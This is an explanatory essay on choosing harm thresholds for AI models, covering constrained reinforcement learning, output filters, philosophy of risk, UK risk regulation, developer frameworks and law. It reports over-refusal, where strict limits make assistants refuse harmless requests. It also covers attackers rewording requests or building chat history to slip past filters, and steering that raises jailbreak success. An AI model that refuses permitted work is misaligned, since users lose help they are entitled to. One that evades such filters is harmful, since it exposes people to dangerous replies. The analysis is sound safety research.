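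If costs can't be negative, a zero budget also breaks Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly under budget and which many guarantees assume. In the example, the dual problem still gives the right value, 0.307, but the Lagrangian only approaches it as λ grows. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* assumes Slater's condition and notes that the best λ may not be finite if the search is unbounded, so it searches only up to a chosen maximum. With non-negative costs and a zero budget, the search would return that maximum, which amounts to a fixed penalty.

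Safe RLHF avoided this problem in its first round, when d was zero, because its cost scores could be negative.

### Limits on each action

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023), tried to train simulated robots whose finished policies would never act unsafely. They explain that a near-zero limit on violations over a whole episode works badly because the robot can hardly avoid exceeding it over thousands of steps, and the total doesn't show which action was at fault. Often the robot either stops improving at its task or stays over the limit.

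A limit on the cost of each single step has a different problem. A car that is going too fast may be unable to avoid a crash by the time the crash is one step away. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the expected future cost of every action:

$$Q_c(s,a) \le \delta$$

Here Q_c(s, a) is the expected total cost from now on if the robot takes action a in state s, with later costs counting for less. They set δ to 0.1 and scored every unsafe step as 1. If each step of delay reduces the weight of a cost by 1 per cent, a certain crash 100 steps ahead counts as 0.37, so the rule excludes any action that leads to it. But the rule limits an average, so it allows an action with a 10 per cent chance of one immediate violation and no later ones, because the expected cost is exactly 0.1.

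The researchers compared several ways of enforcing such limits. *Projection* replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one predicted to be safe. *Recovery* switches to a second, cautious policy when the predicted risk is too high. Two other methods use multipliers, either one for all states or a separate one for each state. Their own method first trains the policy with a large fixed penalty on any excess over the limit, then makes up to 20 small adjustments to each chosen action. The table gives the percentage of steps that were unsafe after training, averaged over five runs.

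| Task | No limit | Projection | Recovery | One multiplier | Multiplier per state | Penalty and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running under a speed limit | 95.34 | 12.73 | 15.10 | 27.17 | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| Balancing a pole | 12.89 | 6.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Flying in a circle | 48.40 | 18.79 | 6.22 | 5.77 | 6.33 | 0.17 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 5.41 | 5.17 | 4.06 | 2.47 | 1.84 | 1.49 |
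| Pushing a cube past an obstacle | 12.56 | 6.28 | 0.66 | 6.28 | 3.48 | 0.17 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.81 | 2.59 | 2.83 | 1.85 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Only one method reached zero violations, and only on one task. Projection failed partly because it used a linear estimate of cost and looked only one step ahead. Recovery suffered from errors in the predicted risk. Its two policies can also work against each other and leave a robot stuck near the edge of the safe region.

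The combined method needed both of its stages. On the speed-limit task, unsafe steps fell to 5 per cent with the penalty alone, 39 per cent with the correction alone and 0.63 per cent with both. The combined method took about five times as long to choose an action, though it could still make 400 decisions a second. Its main drawback was lower performance on the task with hazards, where the robot earned 6.4 points, compared with 13.7 for a robot with no limit. As with over-refusal, the robot gives up useful actions along with dangerous ones.

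All these robots also behaved unsafely while learning. Zhang and colleagues did not try to prevent this. They say that doing so usually requires a known model of the robot's surroundings or a carefully designed safety function.

### Blocking and replacing replies

For a language model, the nearest equivalent to projection is a filter. A second program scores the finished reply and, if the score is too high, sends a refusal instead or has the model generate another reply. A perfect filter would stop every forbidden reply from reaching the user, which no finite λ can do.

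Real filters make mistakes in both directions. In the test described earlier, the cost model from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* missed 8 of 534 harmful replies and flagged 22 of 466 harmless ones. Suppose a filter with those error rates checks a million replies, of which 1,000 are harmful. It blocks about 985 of the harmful replies and lets 15 through. It also blocks about 47,000 harmless ones, so 98 per cent of the replies it blocks are harmless. A stricter cut-off would let fewer harmful replies through but block more harmless ones.

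The share of users who get a risky reply also depends on what the system does after the filter blocks one. With no penalty on violations, the assistant in the two-reply example writes the risky reply 73 per cent of the time. If the system replaces each flagged reply with a refusal, 1.1 per cent of users get the risky one. If it keeps asking for new replies until one passes, the figure rises to 4.1 per cent, because the model has more chances to produce a risky reply that the filter misses.

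A filter works better on a model that already has a low violation rate. If training has reduced risky replies to 10 per cent, a filter that replaces flagged replies with refusals lowers the rate to 0.15 per cent. Training alone would need a λ of about 7.5 to reach that rate. This assumes that the filter's misses don't depend on what the model writes. If developers train the model against the filter, or attackers keep rewording their requests, more of the risky replies will be ones the filter can't recognise.

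Prohibitions in training, such as SafeDPO's limit on every reply, cause over-refusal in a similar way, because when a harmless reply is wrongly marked as a violation, no gain in helpfulness can make up for it.

### How much risk a prohibition can allow

Moral philosophers face the same problem with absolute prohibitions. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. Someone who holds that intentionally killing an innocent person is always wrong needs to know how likely it must be that the skier is innocent before the prohibition applies.

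If a rule forbids every action that has any chance of causing a violation, it allows almost nothing. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives the example that whatever you do, there is some chance it breaks a promise you have forgotten. An assistant under such a rule could hardly answer a chemistry question. If the rule instead forbids only actions that are certain to cause a violation, it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.

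The remaining option is to set a risk threshold, such as 5 per cent, but acts that are each permitted can together exceed it. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, illustrates this with a doctor who must never harm a patient and has two patients to treat. Suppose each treatment has an independent 4 per cent chance of doing harm. The doctor may treat either patient but not both, because the chance of harming at least one of them would be 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent.

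Huemer applies the argument to criminal trials. If courts must be absolutely certain of guilt so that they never punish an innocent person, they can never convict anyone. If they accept less certainty, the system as a whole is virtually certain to punish some innocent people, and everyone who sets it up knows that. Releasing an assistant is much more like setting up a court system than like treating one patient, because even a one-in-a-million risk per reply will produce about a thousand violations in a billion replies.

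### Whose risk counts

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend thresholds by asking what each individual is entitled to object to. In the two-patient example, each patient faces a 4 per cent risk, which is within the limit. Nobody faces the combined risk of 7.84 per cent, so nobody can object to it, and the doctor may treat both.

Lee-Stronach replies that the same problem arises with a single patient. If one person needs three treatments, each with a 4 per cent risk, their total risk is 11.5 per cent. The doctor again seems allowed to give each treatment but not all of them. The defence also works only if groups have no rights of their own and the doctor's duty is owed to particular people, not to whoever happens to be harmed.

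For an assistant, the individualist answer works best when each reply puts a different person at risk, as when the assistant gives bad medical advice to the person asking. It works much less well for biological weapons. Every reply that might help someone make one adds to the risk for the same population, so each person could object to the total risk.

Patrick Hawley suggested a different repair, ruling out every option above the threshold, including combinations, and then choosing among the rest. The doctor would then treat only one patient. Lee-Stronach points out that this doesn't help if the doctor has to treat both.

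Lee-Stronach's later article, *Morality, Uncertainty*, shows that the problem doesn't depend on the particular threshold. If a theory allows some risky acts and forbids others, and judges each act by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities without considering the alternatives, it needs some kind of fixed cut-off. It can then give conflicting verdicts on the same acts, depending on whether they are described one by one or as a series. A theory can avoid this by comparing the available options, for example by forbidding any act that carries more risk of serious wrong than necessary. That rule is sensible for a doctor who has to choose a drug, but an assistant can nearly always refuse. If refusing carries the least risk, the rule would make the assistant refuse almost everything.

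### Putting a price on a violation

Giving violations infinite weight fails as a way to prohibit them, as Martin Smith explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. His example is a doctor choosing between three drugs that cure a fatal disease but may also kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The last is obviously the best choice, but if death counts as an infinite loss, multiplying it by any positive probability still gives an infinite loss, so all three drugs come out equally bad. Likewise, training with an infinite λ couldn't rank an assistant that commits a violation in one of every five replies below one that does so in one of every hundred million.

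*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) argues that an absolutist can use ordinary expected utility, which ranks acts by their expected value. Lee-Stronach's thesis gives a numerical example in which saving a life is worth 10, while the total value of curing headaches approaches 10 but never reaches it. No number of cured headaches therefore outweighs saving a life for certain. But a 1 per cent chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1, so a large number of certain cures, worth about 5, outweighs it.

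The same approach could apply to harm. If all the ordinary help an assistant could give is worth less than 10 and a grave violation counts as a loss of 1,000, no amount of help can justify a risk of 1 per cent or more. If the violation counts as a loss of only 10, enough help could justify almost any risk. The ratio between these two values therefore sets the largest risk that any benefit can justify, and someone still has to choose that ratio. In training, this means combining a fixed penalty with a reward that levels off.

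Separate decisions cause trouble here too. Suppose a donor who has already paid for thousands of headache cures receives more money. If the earlier cures count, further ones are worth almost nothing and the donor should try to save the life. If they don't, the donor should pay for more cures. Ignoring earlier cures has the odd result that paying in instalments does more good than paying all at once, while counting them makes the value of a cure depend on help given long ago to other people. Lee-Stronach discusses Lazar's suggestion that it should matter whether the same people benefit each time, since those already helped may have a weaker claim. Martin Smith's more basic objection is that levelling off places different values on the wellbeing of different people, even though the last person's headache hurts as much as the first person's.

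Smith prefers to ignore sufficiently small risks. Barrington (2022) examines this approach critically in *Deontological decision theory*. One problem is that the result depends on how one divides the possible outcomes. For example, a developer who ignores risks below 1 per cent would have to act on a 4 per cent risk of poisoning, but could ignore the same risk by listing it as eight separate poisons at 0.5 per cent each. To avoid this, Smith defines a negligible risk by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how improbable it is.

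### The case for refusing to set a price

Weighing a harm against its benefits implies that enough benefit would justify it. Lee-Stronach asks whether a society may secure its happiness by having one innocent child tortured, and observes that some people find the calculation itself repugnant. They think anyone who asks how many people would benefit has misunderstood why the torture is wrong.

Another argument uses a version of Russian roulette in which the player picks one revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which is loaded, spins the cylinder and fires at someone for fun. The risk may be lower than in many everyday activities, but the player still wrongs the victim. If that is right, a limit on probability alone misses part of what makes such acts wrong.

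An absolute prohibition also has a practical justification that doesn't depend on any moral theory. Under a fixed penalty, anything that raises the estimated benefit of a forbidden reply makes that reply more likely, whether the benefit is real, an error in the reward model or a story invented by the user. Under a prohibition, the estimated benefit doesn't affect the decision. The user can still try to disguise the request as a permitted one, but can't succeed merely by making it sound more important.

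These arguments are strongest for a narrow class of severe harms that are easy to recognise and where little is lost by refusing. They are weak for broad categories such as "controversial topics", where many harmless replies are close to the boundary. One could narrow a prohibition by applying it only to intentional harm, as the doctrine of double effect does. Huemer doubts that this solves the problem, because an agent can intend to harm someone without being sure that the person is innocent. Similarly, an assistant often knows exactly what it is explaining but not what the user will do with it.

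### What developers prohibit

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, mostly sets out considerations for them to weigh, but also names some things they should never do. These "hard constraints" include never giving meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) reports another requirement, that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity.

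When it announced the document, Anthropic said that firm rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable, more transparent and easier to test, but that they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw or when a model follows them too rigidly. Even a hard constraint leaves room for judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as "meaningful" assistance. A general explanation of how bacteria grow is of some use to almost anyone who works with them, so deciding which assistance is meaningful also involves deciding how much risk to accept.

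The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains several kinds of rule. An overview written mainly for human readers includes a section of "red-line principles", and is followed by direct instructions to the model and an order of priority for conflicting instructions. Some red lines bind the company and not the model. OpenAI promises, for example, never to use system messages, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation, to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products such as ChatGPT. Testing the model's replies can't fully establish whether the company has kept that promise. An earlier edition had a narrow category of prohibited content, which covered only sexual content involving minors.

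OpenAI's safe-completion training, the method used in GPT-5, gives every severe violation a score of zero. The best policy can still commit violations, and how often it does depends on the score of the safe alternative. In a hypothetical case, the reference model is equally likely to produce a severe violation or a safe reply, and the KL weight is 0.1. If the safe reply scores 0.9, the best policy commits the violation about 0.01 per cent of the time. If the safe reply scores 0.4, the rate is 1.8 per cent, and if it is a curt refusal that scores 0.1, the rate is 27 per cent. Under this kind of score, teaching the model to give useful safe answers also reduces violations.

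### A rule and a measured rate

A model can be given the rule "never help with a bioweapon" and still help in 2 of 10,000 test attempts. The test result is an estimate of how often the model breaks the rule.

Anthropic acknowledges this gap when it says that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and it promises to report differences in its system cards, which describe its models. It applies the constitution only to its main, generally available models, because some specialised ones don't fully fit it. According to the legal scholar Yuval Shany, the constitution gives little detail on how the company uses it in training (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Fortune reports that the model uses its principles to criticise and revise its own replies during training. This may teach a rule well, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will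 never break it.

No finite test can show that a model's violation rate is zero. If a model commits no violations in 3,000 independent attempts, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing at the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million attempts without a violation. Both results apply only to the kinds of prompt tested.

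The prohibition still affects what a developer should do about a failure. If a budget allows 2 violations in 10,000 replies, a model with exactly that rate meets its target, and training need not reduce the rate further. Under a prohibition, the developer should investigate and fix both violations, even if they expect others to remain.

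## Who sets the threshold and how it is justified

In research papers, the researchers usually set the limit on violations, and they pick a number that suits the experiment. To justify a limit by the harm it permits, someone would have to estimate the real injuries and losses that a model's scores correspond to, then argue that people should accept them. Lawmakers have mostly left both tasks to developers.

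### How papers choose d

Researchers disagree about who sets the threshold. Ray and colleagues say the human designer does, while Liu and colleagues call it user-specified. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) imagines an operator who wants a model to help with at most a few per cent of harmful requests and to refuse at most a few per cent of legitimate ones. In the experiments, the researchers set the thresholds themselves.

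Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps in every constrained run, whatever the robot, the task or the density of hazards. A common limit makes algorithms easier to compare, but nothing suggests that 25 unsafe steps are equally tolerable when a robot knocks vases and when it runs into moving objects. The choice matters because they also propose ranking every agent that breaks its limit below every agent that keeps it, so a robot that does its job well but averages 26 unsafe steps would rank below one that averages 25 and achieves nothing.

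Dai and colleagues list their thresholds in a table of training settings, alongside the learning rates. They explain much more fully why they set a different threshold, the one for accepting a batch of labels, at 90 per cent agreement. They say that full agreement was unrealistic and too expensive, and that insisting on it might have added the researchers' own biases. Du and colleagues set the limit on each reply to 0 "for simplicity".

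*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA) sets its thresholds to suit each starting model and defends this choice as principled because costs followed the limit across a range of thresholds. That result is evidence that the method can enforce a limit, but not that the chosen thresholds were the right ones.

Ramirez and colleagues write that requirements in deep learning are often thresholds set from outside. A phone's memory limit is one example. But none of these language-model papers derives the threshold d from an amount of real-world harm.

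### From a score to a violation rate

The first thing such a derivation needs is a score whose average means something. Han trained a small model that reads images as well as text, with one budget for harmful help on harmful prompts and another for refusals on harmless ones, both usually 10 per cent. A second model, the scorer, gave each reply a probability of being harmful or of being a refusal. Training compared the average of those probabilities with the budget. If the average overstates the true rate by b, and λ settles somewhere between zero and its cap, then

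$$\text{true rate} = d - b$$

With a budget of 10 per cent, a scorer that overstates the violation rate by 4 points results in a true rate of 6 per cent, and one that understates it by 4 points results in 14 per cent.

A scorer can have this fault even if it ranks replies perfectly. Han distorted one scorer's probabilities without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power 0.3, which turns 0.1 into 0.5, made both budgets seem permanently exceeded, and both multipliers climbed to their cap in all three runs. Cubing each probability, which turns 0.1 into 0.001, made both budgets seem met, so the penalties switched off. In that case, 12.2 per cent of replies to hostile test prompts were harmful, compared with 7.5 per cent with the undistorted scorer.

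Ordinary scorers can fail in the same way. One freely available model estimated the average probability of refusal on harmless prompts at 18 per cent, when the labelled rate was 2 per cent. With that 16-point overestimate, meeting a 10 per cent budget would have required a true refusal rate of −6 per cent, which is impossible. Training therefore kept raising the penalty for refusing, which made the harm budget harder to meet. Han then corrected the probabilities with labels from another language model. About 200 labels per question cut the error to around one percentage point, and harm on the test prompts fell from 7.6 to 4.8 per cent.

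An error of one percentage point is tolerable when the budget is 10 per cent, but it is a hundred times a budget of one violation in 10,000 replies.

Whether a model is found to meet its budget also depends on the judge used to measure its harm rate. One model trained with a 10 per cent budget had a measured rate of 7.6 per cent with a judge given only text, and 15.0 per cent with one also given the images. A human annotator labelled 200 replies from the experiments, and from those labels Han projected a rate of 9.1 per cent for the same model. Han relies mainly on the text judge because it agreed more closely with the annotator. This is sensible, but one annotator and 200 replies are little evidence for choosing between judges.

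A stated budget may have no effect. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares several replies to the same prompt and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. On a harmful prompt in Han's set-up, raising λ widens the differences between the replies' rewards, but the rescaling reverses this. With the corrected scorer and standard GRPO, λ rose above 3, yet 10.2 per cent of test replies were harmful, compared with 8.9 per cent with no budget. The 4.8 per cent result came from a version of the algorithm that preserves the effect of λ.

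### From a test to harm in the world

Whoever sets the threshold has to estimate the rate of violations in use from the rate measured in a test. The model that gave harmful replies to 4.8 per cent of the prompts in Han's main test did so for 12.8 per cent of those in HADES, a set of attacks that hide their intent in specially made images. People can also try an attack more than once. In a separate test that allowed three attempts per prompt, 10.3 per cent of attacks on a model trained with the corrected scorer succeeded at least once.

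These figures are all for hostile prompts. If one real prompt in 1,000 is hostile, rates of 4.8 and 12.8 per cent mean 48 and 128 harmful replies per million prompts, plus any the model gives to ordinary users. Researchers outside the company can seldom check what share of real prompts is hostile.

The remaining step is from violations to harm:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times v \times q \times s$$

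N is the number of replies in a year, v is the share that are violations, q is the chance that a violation leads to harm, and s is the average severity of that harm.

Suppose an assistant gives a million replies a day and one in 10,000 is a violation. That makes 100 violations a day, or 36,500 a year. The table uses invented chances to show what this could mean if all the violations were of one type.

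| Type of violation | Chance that it leads to harm | Expected harm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tactless remark | 1 in 2 that it offends someone | 18,250 people offended |
| Bad advice about a debt | 1 in 100 that the user loses £500 | £182,500 lost |
| Dangerous medical advice | 1 in 10,000 that the user dies | 3.65 deaths |
| Help with a weapon | 1 in a billion that it leads to an attack killing 10,000 people | 0.365 deaths |

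The same violation rate could be a nuisance or a scandal, depending on the harm each violation causes. In the last row, the expected number of deaths is lower than for medical advice, but that figure assumes one attack about every 27,000 years. It rests on a chance of one in a billion, which nobody can reliably estimate. If the true chance were one in a million, the expected number of deaths would be 365.

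To derive a threshold, the developer starts from the harm it will tolerate and works back to a violation rate. If it tolerates one death from medical advice every ten years, the 365 million replies in a year may contain 1,000 violations, not 36,500. The limit is then about one in 365,000. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the model meets this limit need about 1.1 million replies without a violation. If use grows tenfold, the number of deaths will too, unless the developer makes the limit ten times stricter.

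Older industries do state limits in terms of harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite the American aviation standard, which allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. They note that such limits apply to a specific intended use. Engineers know roughly what an aircraft will do and what happens if it can't land, but people use a chat assistant for almost anything, so q and s vary from one conversation to the next.

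### Grounds for choosing a number

Even a perfect conversion from scores to deaths wouldn't tell anyone how many deaths to tolerate.

The easiest way to justify a threshold is to argue that a new system should be no worse than what it replaces. European transport regulation has a rule of this kind, which allows a new system to add no more risk than the best existing ones. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers also compare risks with a baseline, but they choose different ones: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline moves, total risk can grow without any release looking dangerous. For example, if each new model raises a risk by 5 per cent over the previous one and its developer dismisses the increase as negligible, the risk after 20 releases is 2.65 times what it was.

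Comparison with humans has a different weakness. An assistant may give bad medical advice less often than a doctor and still do more damage, because one fault in a model affects everyone who asks a similar question. But the comparison is fair to users who would otherwise have no doctor at all, so I wouldn't discard it. (A limit based on what people would do without the assistant at least has a connection to their interests, which a limit based on a rival's product doesn't.)

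Another approach is to weigh costs against benefits. The shadow price λ already measures the reward given up for each violation avoided, which can be compared with the value of avoiding that violation, in the same units. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that regulators can deliberately weight the comparison towards safety. If a company values preventing a death at £2 million and multiplies that by three, it should pay up to £6 million for a precaution expected to prevent one.

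HSE also gives the main objection, which is that this method puts no upper limit on risk. With enough benefit to others, it could justify exposing a few people to almost any risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or when nobody can price the harms. They mention an alternative from climate planning, in which planners test each option against many plausible futures. In the medical example, a developer could look for a limit that remains acceptable whether one violation in 1,000 or one in 100,000 kills someone. This approach would avoid false precision, but if the worst plausible future is bad enough, it may lead to a recommendation not to release the model.

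Regulators may also ask for the best available precautions, whatever the risk. HSE objects that this would make furniture factories install the equipment that keeps medicine factories clinically clean. An AI developer who tightens the threshold d until training fails applies a similar standard, and could end up with a very cautious assistant for tasks that were never dangerous.

### An upper limit with pressure below it

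HSE's own framework combines these approaches. It sets a level above which a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefit, apart from exceptional cases. For the risk of death, that level is about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them for society's benefit. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, but only if whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it regularly. HSE published the framework in 2001 and still presents it as the approach its inspectors use to evaluate risks.

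Suppose the million daily replies go to 100,000 people who each receive ten. In a year, each person gets 3,650 replies and, on average, 0.365 violations. If each violation is dangerous medical advice with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the user, each person's annual risk of death from these replies is about 1 in 27,000. This risk is in the middle region, so the company would have to keep reducing it wherever reasonably practicable.

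An ordinary safety budget doesn't require that, because training has no reason to reduce harm below d. A closer match to HSE's framework would be

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - w c] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \le d$$

Here d is the upper limit and w is a fixed penalty that still applies within it. The developer has to choose two numbers instead of one, but each serves only one purpose. The limit rules out harm that nobody should have to bear, and the penalty reflects the value of avoiding each harm even within the limit.

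A limit on individual risk doesn't limit the total number of deaths. If the assistant's audience grows to 100 million people with the same habits, each person's risk is still 1 in 27,000, but the expected number of deaths is 3,650 a year. HSE recognises that society may reject a total even when the average person's risk is low. It therefore has a separate criterion for major industrial sites, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. That criterion applies to single accidents, so it wouldn't cover 3,650 separate deaths.

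That criterion came from a political decision about industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames, rather than a calculation from first principles. Parliament discussed studies of the plants, the operators made improvements, and ministers then judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam, so AI developers can't simply adopt it.

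HSE also reports the criticism that rules built on everyone's right to protection often rely on unrealistic worst cases, which exaggerate risk and make precautions too expensive. It says its upper limits rarely matter in practice, because most industries do much better. Construction workers, for example, had an annual death rate of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000. The limits apply only to deaths, so they give no guidance on how many insults, privacy violations or false statements about a politician are tolerable.

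### Consent, and who bears the harm

A limit might be justified because the people exposed to the risk agreed to it. A user who knows that one reply in 10,000 will be dangerous, and still uses the assistant, has less reason to complain than one who didn't know. But someone harmed by a fraud or weapon that the assistant helped create may never have used the assistant. Requiring each person's consent would give everyone a veto, and hardly any technology could then be used.

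Deliberation is more practical. HSE describes its boundaries as the result of long discussion and negotiation, which reflect what the people involved value and what is feasible. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to consult the public or to convene panels from several interested groups. They also report that methods for involving affected people are still limited, and that some critics expect the underlying inequality of power to remain even if technical efforts include many viewpoints. A company that chooses the panel, the question and the evidence can influence the answer without being dishonest. A panel also needs to know what the violations are, because a limit of "one in 10,000" means little unless its members know whether it refers to tactless remarks or poisonings.

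All of these methods become less trustworthy when the person applying them profits from a loose limit and someone else suffers the harm. HSE gives the example of gas in Britain, where the average annual risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, lower than the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. But some landlords saved money by skipping simple safety checks on their heating systems, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with firm enforcement despite the low average.

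An AI developer is in a similar position to those landlords because it earns money from a more helpful assistant while users or strangers bear much of the harm. Harmful replies can also bring lawsuits and drive customers away, which gives the developer some reason to prevent them, but this incentive is strongest for harms that people notice and can trace to the model. One standard technique, which Ziosi and colleagues call risk-bearing capacity, is to estimate how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. For a large company, that could be far more than its users would accept.

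An outside regulator is also biased, in its case towards caution, because it will be blamed for a visible disaster but get little credit for the useful answers that a looser limit would have allowed. Users lose those answers when the limit is too strict, and they also suffer some of the harm from violations.

### Who decides today

The people who write the labelling rules make the first decision, because they define what counts as a violation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* counts anything open to malicious use as unsafe. A team with a narrower rule would measure a lower violation rate for the same model, and could meet the same threshold d without changing any of the model's replies.

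Developers then decide whether to release the model. At the AI summit in Seoul, 16 developers signed commitments on the safety of their most advanced systems, and companies have since published safety frameworks. The thresholds in these frameworks differ from d. Each is usually a capability, such as being able to give substantial help with a major cyberattack, paired with the precautions the company will take if a model has it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the thresholds are largely qualitative, based on capabilities, or both.

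A capability shows that harm is possible but not how likely it is, because likelihood also depends on who wants to cause the harm and what defences they face. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes precautions harder to justify, because the developer can't connect them to a particular reduction in harm.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework 4 per cent on setting a risk tolerance. The framework says the company won't tolerate certain risks of "severe harm", but doesn't define the term, and it promises to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level. The reviewers accept that the science of measuring AI risk is immature, but argue that the company will be working with some tolerance anyway, so it should state what that is, ideally as a probability and a severity. I find this convincing because a rough number can be corrected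 if it turns out to be wrong, while nobody can show that a risk has exceeded an "appropriate" level.

Operators, the companies that build products on someone else's model, have less control. They can't change a limit that the developer enforced in training, though a method such as LARA would let them set their own. However, they can easily change the model's instructions. In Han's experiments, telling the original model to decline harmful requests cut harm on the main test from 17.1 to 5.0 per cent. But the model then refused 25 per cent of harmless questions that looked risky, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained with corrected budgets.

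### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires the risk remaining in a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable", but gives no number. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the EU has a code of practice, which its chairs describe on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. According to the site's summary, companies that sign the code commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed with developing or releasing a model.

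The signatories choose the criteria themselves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must define measurable levels of risk in advance, based on what models can do. A company may therefore choose a generous limit, but it isn't supposed to loosen that limit when a release is due.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk partly by the size of the harm, which must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, but the law sets no maximum probability. HSE's criterion for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency as well. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, relies on safety documents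 that developers write themselves and doesn't state a permitted violation rate.

Setting the limit before testing matters even when the developer chooses the number. Suppose a system card reports 3 violations in 10,000 replies. If the company had promised at most 2, the model has failed. If it had promised only an "acceptable" rate, no reported rate could clearly count as a failure. If it chose a limit of 5 after seeing the result, the model was certain to pass. The company also has to fix the test in advance, because easier prompts can help a model pass just as a looser limit can. When reading a system card, I would therefore look for an earlier document that gives a limit in the same units for the same test.

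### Budgets that vary with context

A single limit for all conversations does not account for the differences in severity shown in the table. A developer could allow one tactless remark in 1,000 replies but only one dangerous medical answer in a million. The system would then need to recognise which limit applies, and users could try to influence that decision, for example by presenting a medical question as part of a story.

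Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, go further and let the system estimate its own budget. They study simulated control tasks in which the tolerated cost changes over time and the stated budget may be out of date or inaccurate. The system examines its recent actions, rewards and costs, infers what the budget probably is, and combines the two figures:

$$d_{\text{used}} = (1-\alpha)\, d_{\text{stated}} + \alpha\, d_{\text{inferred}}$$

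The weight α grows with the system's confidence in its estimates, up to a fixed maximum. Bui and Huynh report that their method kept to its constraints better than existing methods did when budgets drifted.

Combining the stated budget with an inferred one is useful if the stated budget is wrong. But if the developer states 0.02, the system infers 0.10 and the weight on the inferred budget, α, is 0.6, the limit becomes 0.068, more than three times the stated budget. A confident but wrong inference would loosen the limit just when a person might want to enforce it. For a chat assistant, it would also give users a reason to build up a history that makes harmful answers look normal. It would be safer to use the lower of the two budgets, so that inference could only tighten the limit. The system would then sometimes be too cautious, and a person would have to correct the stated budget.

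### Limiting the loss of usefulness instead

One can also reverse the problem and maximise safety while limiting how much usefulness the system may lose. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, do this for *steering vectors*, which are patterns that a developer adds to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour without retraining. Steering a model towards or away from an unrelated trait, such as self-awareness, can make it easier to trick into harmful replies. They look for the part of the vector that causes this and remove it. Their method minimises the loss of safety while limiting how far the steering effect may change and allowing no increase in false refusals.

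The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded. One comparison removes a known "refusal direction", the pattern most closely associated with a model's refusals.

| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed | Learned harmful part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

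The method more than reversed the damage on the two Qwen models and reversed most of it on Llama. But the limit on lost steering effect has little independent justification. Li and Kasneci chose it by experiment, as the smallest value that restored safety to roughly the unsteered model's level while keeping the intended effect. Their main standard was therefore this safety baseline, and they adjusted the limit to meet it.

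In the two-reply example without a KL penalty, a budget of 10 per cent violations and a minimum average reward of 1.10 lead to the same policy, but they have different effects if the rewards change. The budget keeps violations at 10 per cent whether the extra reward for a risky reply doubles from 1 to 2 or halves. With the minimum reward, violations can fall to 5 per cent if the extra reward doubles, but must rise to 20 per cent if it halves. The reversed design, which sets a minimum reward, therefore suits a developer who has promised customers a certain quality of service. It offers much less to the people exposed to the harm, because it doesn't guarantee them any limit on violations.

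A developer can promise to limit both harm and refusals by constraining the two together, as Han did. Sometimes no policy satisfies both limits, and the developer then has to decide openly which promise to weaken.
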